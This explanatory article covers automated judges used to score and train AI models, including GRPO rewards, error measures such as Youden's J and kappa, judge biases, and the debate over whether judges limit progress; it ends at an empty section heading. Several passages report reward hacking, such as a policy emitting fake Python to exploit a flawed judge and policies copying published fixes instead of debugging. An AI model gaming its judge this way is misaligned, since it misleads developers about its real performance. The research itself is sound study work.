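# Judge quality as the bottleneck in training and evaluating AI systems on open-ended tasks

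## What is an automated judge, and where is it used?

An automated judge is a procedure that scores the output of an AI system without a person having to read it. Some judges are short programs that compare a final number with an answer key. Others are sets of software tests, and many are AI models that score text such as essays or medical advice. Researchers also call a judge a "verifier" or "grader", and they use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" when the judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

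Judges are mainly used to score benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, and to supply the reward in training, the number that the training algorithm tries to raise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on training better judges, points out that judging enters at every stage of a model's development. A judge can also help after training by picking the best of several answers.

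A wrong verdict on a benchmark misstates a model's score but leaves the model unchanged. During training, the same error changes the model, because the algorithm makes whatever the judge rewards more frequent.

The difficulty is greatest on open-ended tasks, which have no single correct answer for a program to compare against. A program cannot check a travel blog post the way it checks a sum, because thousands of different posts would be good and nobody can list them all in advance.

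### One step of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. A common algorithm for language models is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The company later used it to train its reasoning models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings for one of them, R1-Zero.

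A step began with 32 questions. For each question the policy wrote 16 outputs, with some randomness in the choice of words so that they differed. The judge then gave every output a reward. On a mathematics problem this meant reading the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box at the end, and comparing it with the key. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right tags, which the example below ignores.)

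GRPO next compares each output with the others written for the same question. If a group of $G$ outputs has rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the "advantage" of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: a cap on how much one update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from an earlier copy of itself. Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average for that purpose and saves the expense.

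Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right, and the judge correctly gives each of them 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the judge also accepts one wrong output, all five accepted outputs get an advantage of about +1.48. Training then reinforces the wrong output as much as the right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before, because the formula depends only on the judge's rewards, not on whether an output is good. If the judge gives all 16 outputs the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

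R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 outputs per step. Each output needed a verdict, and the total of about 5.3 million was too many for people to supply by hand.

### Kinds of judge

An **answer checker** extracts the final answer from an output and compares it with a reference answer. A **test suite** runs a program the policy wrote and checks its behaviour on prepared cases. Both are ordinary software that takes little compute and returns the same verdict every time, but a checker needs a reference answer and a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

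A **reward model** is a neural network that developers train to rate the quality of an output with a single number. They usually train it on pairs of outputs in which the better one is labeled. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare the outputs in each pair four times, in shuffled order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

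A **prompted language model** is a general-purpose model that judges an output by following written instructions, with no special training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe two basic forms, in which the model either scores one answer or chooses between two. Either form can include a reference solution, which can help a great deal. On ten mathematics questions, each tried with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

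Comparing two answers directly picks up small differences that a single score misses, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. With eight answers per prompt, scoring each takes eight calls to the judge, and comparing every pair takes 28. Partly for this reason, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used single scores from 0 to 9 for the model judges in its GRPO training. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which allowed finer distinctions than ten whole numbers.

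A **rubric** is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and in the simplest case the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, each classed as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. They observe that an answer checker is a rubric with one criterion, "the answer matches the key".

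### From human feedback to rubrics

The present methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which goes back to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. People compare pairs of outputs, typically providing tens of thousands of labels, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs, so even here the judge inside the training loop is a machine.

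*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. The team wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. A model produced two responses to a provocative prompt, and a model then chose the response that better fitted one of the principles. A reward model trained on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness guided the final stage of training. The team called this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

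It was unclear whether AI feedback was as good as human feedback until *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared them directly. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. For the model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. When evaluators compared the two trained models' summaries with each other, they preferred each equally often. They rated 88% of responses harmless when the model was trained on AI feedback, against 76% with human feedback. By the paper's estimate, AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Dropping the reward model and having a prompted language model score outputs during training worked at least as well.

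Model judges spread through benchmarking in the same year. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Specialised judges followed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) describes how JudgeLM trained smaller models on GPT-4's verdicts, Prometheus 2 offered a rubric-based judge that anyone could download, and JudgeBench and Arena-Hard supplied harder material to judge.

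The most visible progress in training then came from judges that were not language models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model. The policy received 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and following precise instructions. Adding a reward model's score to the checker's only made the results noisier. DeepSeek-R1 brought the approach to wide attention in January 2025. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

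DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of training on reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in long training runs. General requests have no answer key, so there it had little choice but to use reward models. The final R1 model trained on reward models' scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked the same exploitation.

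Liu and colleagues note that RLVR does not carry over easily to tasks where no program can check the quality of the answer, so human or AI feedback remains the usual method there. Much of the work since 2025 has tried to fill this gap. Rubrics are one attempt to bring some of RLVR's rigor to such tasks, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists early uses in instruction following, research assistants and long-form writing. Language-model judges are therefore used in training again, now on the tasks where their judgments are hardest to check.

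### False positives, false negatives and J

A judge that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad output that the judge accepts, such as a program with a bug that no test triggers. A false negative is a good output that the judge rejects, as when the answer key has "1/2", the policy writes "0.5" and the checker compares the two as text.

Suppose a judge sees 100 good outputs and 100 bad ones:

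| | Accepts | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good outputs | 90 | 10 (false negatives) |
| 100 bad outputs | 20 (false positives) | 80 |

Its false negative rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 20%. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two in a single number that Youden proposed in 1950. It is the share of good outputs accepted minus the share of bad outputs accepted:

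$$J = 0.90 - 0.20 = 0.70$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything, or accepts at random, has a J of 0 because it is equally likely to accept good and bad outputs. A judge with a J below 0 is more likely to accept bad outputs than good ones, so its verdicts would be more useful reversed.

J is often more informative than the percentage of correct verdicts. If only 10 of 100 outputs on a hard task are good, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0 and a policy could learn nothing from it. In training with rewards of 1 and 0, the judge in the table gives good outputs an average reward of 0.90 and bad ones 0.20. J is the difference between these averages, which is what the policy has to learn from.

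On open-ended tasks, nobody knows for certain which outputs are good, so researchers check the training judge against a reference judge, usually a stronger model, a panel of models or a group of experts. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a large model with downloadable weights, as their "gold-standard" judge. An error rate measured this way counts disagreements with the reference judge, which also makes errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of judge errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that even in mathematics, researchers must choose whether to assess the reasoning as well as the answer. If they do, accepting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as a false positive.

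### Accuracy, bias and resistance to gaming

"Judge quality" can mean three things, and a judge may have one without the others. One is accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdicts are right on a fixed set of outputs. The error rates and J both measure accuracy.

A biased judge errs in a consistent direction in response to something that should not matter. Zheng and colleagues gave models from 2023 pairs of similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so in only 24%, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. They also padded 23 answers by rewording a list and repeating it, which added no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. They also suspected that judges favour their own writing, but had too little data to establish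 it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for length varies between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may not suit another.

Resistance to gaming matters once a policy trains against the judge. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the judge's score without doing the task better, and it requires no intent. If a judge accepts any answer that opens with a certain phrase, and the policy occasionally opens with that phrase, GRPO will reinforce it like any other success. A test on a fixed set of outputs can miss this flaw because hardly any of them contain the phrase. Occasional random errors by the judge are much less dangerous, since they aren't tied to anything in the output that the policy could learn to repeat.

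For this reason, we cannot determine from J alone how good a judge is for training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built deliberately flawed judges for a fairly simple task and found that training could slow down, stall or collapse depending on the pattern of errors. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted which would happen. Liu and colleagues found a similar result with less artificial judges. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test set about as well as judges that didn't, but the policies trained with the two kinds of judge turned out very different.

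## Why is the judge said to be the limiting factor?

Some researchers think judges now hold AI back more than the models they score, because a flawed judge can send training in the wrong direction. Whitehouse and colleagues open *J1* with the sentence "The progress of AI is bottlenecked by the quality of evaluation," but they assume this without defending it. The fullest defence is *The Verification Horizon*, by the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models (Qwen Team, 2026). It argues that coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks over many steps, can now produce complex programs more easily than anyone can check them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) goes further. It claims that a model cannot surpass its judge's ability to tell good outputs from bad, and that other apparent limits, such as a shortage of training data, are really a shortage of trustworthy judges.

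### The argument step by step

The argument has five premises:

1. Producing plausible outputs has become cheap.
2. Training improves a policy only in ways that the judge rewards.
3. Every judge measures a proxy, a stand-in for what people want.
4. Training against a proxy widens the gap between the proxy and what people want.
5. The same kind of judge often measures the result, so the gap can stay hidden.

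*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) observes that larger models and more compute have improved answer generation more than answer checking. In *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery with AI, a budget $B$ pays for $B/(c+\tau)$ candidates if every candidate needs a check, where $c$ is the cost of producing one and $\tau$ the cost of checking it. Suppose producing a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $10. Then $1,100 pays for 100 candidates. Making production free would raise that to only 110, while halving the cost of checking would raise it to 183. If the two costs were swapped, cutting the cost of production would help more, so whether checking is the limiting factor depends on the task.

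GRPO teaches a model only what the judge rewards, because the rewards are the only measure of quality in its formula. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out that a model judge may write a detailed analysis of an answer, yet standard training keeps only the score. If a well-organised essay with a factual error and an accurate but rambling one both get 6 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from the difference.

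Every judge is a proxy for what people want, because it can check only the requirements that somebody wrote down or that it can guess. Qwen Team argues that people rarely state everything they want, and often discover a requirement only when they see an output that violates it. For example, someone who asks for a booking form may not think to mention that it should refuse dates in the past.

Picking the highest-scoring output among many favours good outputs, but also ones that the judge overrates. Reddy M and Karmakar demonstrated this with very short random programs and two judges. One judge ran each program on eight inputs, and the other, a simple statistical model, predicted its quality from the instructions it contained. A program picked at random got 8% of the results right. When the first judge picked from 2,048 programs, its choice got 83% right. The statistical judge's choices improved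 up to about 512 candidates and then got worse. At 2,048 they got only 10% right, although the scores it gave them kept rising. This judge was crude by design, and in a larger version of the experiment, the quality of its choices levelled off instead of falling.

If a judge favours long answers, training against it makes answers longer, and a similar judge will score this as an improvement, which hides the error. Using several judges helps only in part. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) scores its policies with three leading models from different companies, but still warns that the three may share biases. A shortage of checking does not necessarily slow companies down, either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pressure to automate leads them to deploy unchecked work instead of waiting for review, so risks build up unseen.

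Few people would dispute the premises that judges are proxies and that training follows the reward. Most of the disagreement is about the empirical questions of how far the gap widens and whether it does so before something else stops progress.

### Three requirements and a moving target

Qwen Team lists three things a training judge needs. It must be scalable, meaning cheap enough to score every output in training. It must be faithful, meaning that its verdicts reflect what the user wanted and not some narrower substitute. And it must be robust, so that its verdicts stay faithful on unusual outputs and under pressure from an improving policy. By the team's account, the common methods meet only two of the three:

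| | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (small automatic tests of a program) | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Mostly |
| Language-model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy can exploit them |
| Expert reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |

The table is a rough guide, not a set of measurements. The team's own experiments cast doubt on "mostly", since policies trained on tests learned to look up published fixes instead of debugging. Calling language-model judges "faithful" is also generous, given the errors and biases that Zheng and colleagues found in early ones.

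The team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". A new judge guides the policy well at first, but later the policy either finds outputs that the judge wrongly accepts or gets nearly full marks on everything, leaving it nothing to learn from. Developers then have to improve the judge before the policy can improve further. The team calls this co-evolution and expects it to continue for as long as policies get stronger.

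In a footnote, the paper cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, as further support. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. It does not rule out checking a particular program, which proof assistants do routinely. The case for co-evolution therefore depends more on what happens in training than on the theorem.

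The same reasoning is meant to cover both RLAIF and checking software. In both cases, meaning can get lost when people write down what they want, as principles or as a description of a program, and again when a model or a set of tests applies what they wrote.

People who build training tasks report the problem for both kinds of judge, software tests and language models with a rubric. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI, all at AI companies or at startups that sell training tasks. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

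### Is checking easier than producing?

The idea that checking is the hard part conflicts with a long tradition in computer science. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of encryption, where finding the secret that unlocks a message is practically impossible but confirming a correct one takes a split second. Cook adds that if checking is that much easier, AI's unreliability does not matter much.

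Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, compares a wider range of tasks, and finds that the relation can go either way:

| Task | What checking takes | Compared with producing |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Confirming that the filled grid obeys the rules | Much easier |
| Competition mathematics | Comparing the answer with a key | Much easier, once someone has made the key |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Doing the sum again | About the same |
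| Some data-processing programs | Following another person's code | About the same |
| A factual essay | Looking up every statement | Often harder |
| A new diet | Studying people for years | Much harder |

The mathematics example shows that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key or a good set of tests takes work to write, but can then score millions of outputs. A rubric is an attempt to do the same for open-ended tasks.

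Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training goes best when everyone agrees what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. As evidence, he notes that AI has solved most of the past decade's popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because it leaves few popular hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison.

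*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for research, supports the same conclusion with different evidence. It finds that the successes easiest to trust came from systems that paired a model with an automatic checker. One of them, FunSearch, made advances in mathematics by running every program that its language model proposed. By contrast, the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

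So the law and the bottleneck argument are mostly consistent. If AI quickly masters the tasks that are easy to check, the remaining tasks will mainly be hard to check, and judges will increasingly look like the obstacle.

They do conflict over large software projects. Wei says that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can quickly check that posting a photo works, but not whether the site leaks private messages or fails when a million people log in at once. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on how far people can rely on checking, similarly predicts that close research into almost any keyboard or refrigerator would reveal flaws worth paying to avoid, which buyers miss because they don't know what to look for. Checking is easy when the requirements are few and known, as in Sudoku,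 but a single overlooked input can make a large program faulty, and the checker has to find that input.

### A student can surpass its teacher

A model can exceed its judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) posed the research problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one, and later results show that this is possible. In one experiment, Anthropic used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 4 billion. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0% means the student ends up no better than its teacher and 100% means it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers recovered 23% in seven days, and a group of Claude agents reached 97% after working on the same problem for five more days.

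A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal, and the teacher's labels only have to point it in the right direction. If the teacher's mistakes follow no simple pattern, the student may learn the rule behind the correct labels and ignore the mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that under certain assumptions the student must outperform the teacher. It also warns that too much training makes the student copy the teacher's errors.

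The result refutes the claim that a judge's own ability is a strict limit, but not the weaker claim that judging matters most. The Claude agents could improve their methods because an evaluation server scored each one. According to the news site The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

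Reddy M and Karmakar's own mathematics also fits a slower climb better than a ceiling. Suppose that true quality and the judge's score both follow a bell curve and have correlation $\rho$. If the judge picks the best of $N$ outputs, the expected true quality of its choice is

$$\rho \cdot E[\max\nolimits_N]$$

where $E[\max_N]$ is the quality a perfect judge would obtain, in standard deviations above the average. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets half the benefit, and needs nearly 3,000 candidates to match what a perfect judge achieves with 16. That is expensive, but quality still rises with every extra candidate. Real judges do not follow the formula closely. Some language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% of a perfect judge's benefit with 32 candidates, because they were good at recognising the very best ones.

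### Noise averages out

Random errors are less damaging than they look, because good outputs still receive higher rewards on average as long as J is above 0. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* cites an estimate that training tolerates random reversal of up to 40% of verdicts with little loss, even though 40% reversal leaves J at just 0.2.

But real judges make systematic errors, and a policy can learn them. In the same paper's experiments, a judge of arithmetic answers wrongly accepted any output containing the word "python". The policy learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the judge rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and kept learning. The objection therefore holds for error rates in general, but not for bad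 outputs that a judge reliably accepts.

### Something else may run out first

Training can reinforce only what the policy produces. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and GRPO samples 16 outputs at a time. About 98% of the groups will contain no correct output, and the policy will learn nothing from them, even with a perfect judge that gives 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) calls this lack of exploration a key bottleneck. *ContextRL* (2026) treats it as one of two separate limits. The other is whether the judge can recognise a correct output.

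The starting model may matter even more. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes studies suggesting that RLVR mostly strengthens abilities the model already had. In one, the trained model did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the original model solved more problems when both had many attempts. If that holds generally, the limit lies in the data and training that came before the judge was involved. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) finds the evidence sharply divided, since other experiments produced correct solutions that the original model could not reach.

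Reddy M and Karmakar reply that a good judge removes the data shortage, because a model can then generate its own training material. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without human games, using only the rules to decide who won. This argument is good for data but weaker for exploration, since a judge cannot reward a success that never occurs. A judge can still help by giving partial credit, as a rubric does, so that some failed attempts score higher than others.

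Practitioners name different bottlenecks. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five people named data as a binding constraint on AI that could contribute to research. Two said that models produce plenty of research ideas and that telling the good ones from the bad is harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was producing more training tasks without losing quality. Every such task includes a judge, so this is partly a problem of judge quality, but it also includes finding tasks of the right difficulty and managing the people who write them.

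### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most direct test of whether the judge is the limiting factor is to train copies of one policy on the same tasks with the same compute, change only the judge, and measure the results without relying on any of the judges. If the claim is right, better judges should produce clearly better policies, and improving the judge should help more than spending the same money on compute, tasks or a stronger starting model. If the policies turn out alike, or the money helps more elsewhere, the claim is wrong for those tasks. Plesner and colleagues found that closer agreement with reference judges did not reliably identify the best training judge, which counts against a simple version of the claim.

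Another test is to give a better judge to a policy that has stopped improving. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) did something close to this, using written feedback from a specially trained judge. The policy then solved 31.2% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 29.8% with feedback it wrote itself, so the better judge accounted for only 1.4 percentage points.

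Testing Qwen Team's claim about co-evolution requires comparing a fixed judge with one that developers keep updating. Reddy M and Karmakar made a small comparison of this kind, using GRPO on programming tasks. Against a fixed reward model, the policy's score rose while its true performance, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. When they kept retraining the same reward model on results from running some of the programs, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed one. Retraining it on a language model's verdicts worked less well. Updating the judge therefore helped most when the new information came from outside the models, but essays and medical advice can't be checked by running a program.

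## How accurate are automated judges, and in which direction do they err?

The best language-model judges pick the better of two chatbot answers more than 90% of the time, but they barely beat chance when picking the better of two research proposals. Reported accuracy also depends on how researchers measure it, because a judge that accepts nearly everything can look accurate.

### Agreement, kappa and error rates

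The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and a person reach the same verdict. It overstates a lenient judge's accuracy when most outputs are good. Suppose people call 90 of 100 outputs good and 10 bad, and a judge accepts all 90 good ones and 8 of the bad ones. The judge agrees with people on 92 outputs but misses 80% of the bad ones. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warns of this problem in its guidance on auditing model judges and recommends measures that correct for chance.

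A common one is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the judge and the people decided independently, each accepting outputs at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example, the judge accepts 98% of outputs and people accept 90%, so we would expect them to agree on 88.4% by chance. Kappa is only 0.31, even though they agree on 92%.

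Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If the same judge graded 50 good outputs and 50 bad ones, its kappa would fall to 0.20. J is 0.20 in both cases, because it is calculated from the judge's accuracy on good outputs and on bad outputs separately. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare. Neither kappa nor J shows which way a judge errs, so researchers also have to report the false positive and false negative rates.

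Ties can also affect how accurate a judge appears. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the downsides of safety training in different languages, using a judge that compares pairs of answers. It checked this judge against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on roughly 100 pairs per language. Kappa was only 0.63 to 0.66, but when neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether two answers differed enough to matter, though the judge and the speaker still chose opposite winners in about one in ten of the pairs that neither called a tie.

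### Experts disagree with one another

On open-ended tasks, judges are usually measured against human opinion, and experts disagree. If two experts agree on 77% of cases, a judge that agrees with one of them on 77% does as well as the other expert. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for four models that scored 70 research proposals, measuring how closely each model and individual human reviewers match a human panel's combined verdict. Such a comparison is fair only if the panel's verdict excludes the reviewer's own score, since otherwise reviewers are partly compared with themselves.

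*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model's score is how often it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

Getting usable labels was difficult. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, and at first they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a verdict after the discussion, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

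Transcripts of the researchers' discussions show that about a third of their disagreements came from misread proposals, unclear writing or unfamiliarity with earlier work, which more care could fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. These are real differences of opinion, so perfect agreement would be the wrong target for a judge.

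The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, only narrowly ahead of the other 18 models, whose scores were no higher than guessing could explain. About 95% of the time, guessing on 92 pairs would give a score between about 40% and 60%. The result is even less certain because the pairs overlap, drawing on only 50 proposals. More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5, which scored 48% at the lowest effort setting.

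A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that people in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is right, since researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them. People and models might both do better with more time and better tools. The labels also reflect the tastes of ten people, so a model with sound but different priorities would lose marks. Still, the benchmark kept only pairs in which a researcher saw a large difference in quality, which should have been easy to judge.

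Some benchmarks use models to supply the labels, which is cheaper but can be circular. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, points out that RewardBench 2, a recent test of judges, takes its factual accuracy labels from the consensus of GPT-4o and Claude. A judge from either family could be marked correct for repeating the labellers' mistakes. Kohli used the first version of RewardBench for this reason.

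### Accuracy on different tasks

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests covered RewardBench and natural language inference, in which the judge decides how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had labelled each inference question, and Kohli took the majority's answer as correct.

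| What the judge decides | Compared with | Guessing | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot answers is better (RewardBench) | Fixed labels | 50% | 95.5% |
| Which of two hypotheses better explains an event (AlphaNLI) | Majority of 100 people | 50% | 91.2% |
| Whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI) | Majority of 100 people | 33% | 84.2% |
| The same question, on different texts (MNLI) | Majority of 100 people | 33% | 71.8% |
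| Which of two AI safety proposals is better (TASTE) | Experienced researchers | 50% | 60% |

Weaker judges cannot explain the low score on TASTE, because TASTE's judges were generally newer than Kohli's. The tasks differ in how clear the right answer is. Kohli deliberately included many inference questions on which people disagreed, and on some of them the majority label is only the most popular of several defensible readings. Some of the errors the table counts on these questions are therefore disagreements with a narrow majority.

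Judging a single criterion can also be hard. Gupta and Joshi cite a test by Pan and colleagues in which 18 judges decided whether answers met items on a rubric. On the harder half of the disputed items, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs rejected, so these figures correspond to a J of 0.11 to 0.70. The choice of judge can matter a lot on such items, even if the same judges score similarly on easy ones.

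### Rules reject good answers, models accept bad ones

Mathematics gives the clearest view of the direction of errors, because someone can establish which answers are right. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Judge | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

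A rule recognises only the forms of a correct answer that its programmer anticipated, so it rejects correct answers written any other way. A language model accepts more forms, but it can also accept a wrong answer that looks plausible, especially if it could not have solved the problem itself.

False positives are most damaging on hard problems, where most answers are wrong. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and 100 are correct. At the error rates in the table, the language model would accept about 84 correct answers and 302 wrong ones, so nearly four in five accepted answers would be wrong. The rule would accept about 90 answers, all correct.

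Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers. Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that one such checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct, rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Gupta and Joshi cite rejection rates of 7% to 14% for correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% for those on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms.

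Much of a rule-based checker's error comes from its settings. Xin tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most permissive accepted 95.2%. Xin also found an unusual false positive in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more, presumably because it allowed for rounding.

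The pattern has exceptions, and a model can be too strict. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A rule can be too lenient if it checks something easier than the real task. For example, a test suite can pass code with a bug it doesn't test for. Knowing what a judge compares the output with therefore helps predict its errors more than knowing whether it is a program or a model.

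A judge's error rates can also change with the model it grades. Zhou and colleagues studied judges that had no reference answer. The judges caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are more convincing. They also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Error rates that developers measure before training may therefore be lower than the judge's error rates later, when the policy has improved.

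### Order of presentation

A preference for one position is the easiest bias to test for, since researchers only have to swap the two answers and ask the judge again. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, does this for all 1,200 of its pairs. It also checks automatically that the texts have changed places, since a faulty swap would make a biased judge look consistent.

The order of the answers still affects recent models' judgments. Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preferred one by up to 25 percentage points. All nine judges Kohli tested on RewardBench favoured the answer labelled "A", despite instructions to ignore the order.

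The usual remedy is to average the verdicts from both orders. Suppose a judge gives a proposal a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 57.5%, which still slightly favors the proposal. Averaging removes the advantage of position but does not improve the judge's assessment of quality. On TASTE, the models whose verdicts changed most when the order changed also tended to score worst, even though the benchmark averages over both orders. One explanation is that position matters most when the judge has little other basis for choosing. If so, a large change after swapping is a sign that the judge cannot reliably tell the two outputs apart.

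### Length and formatting

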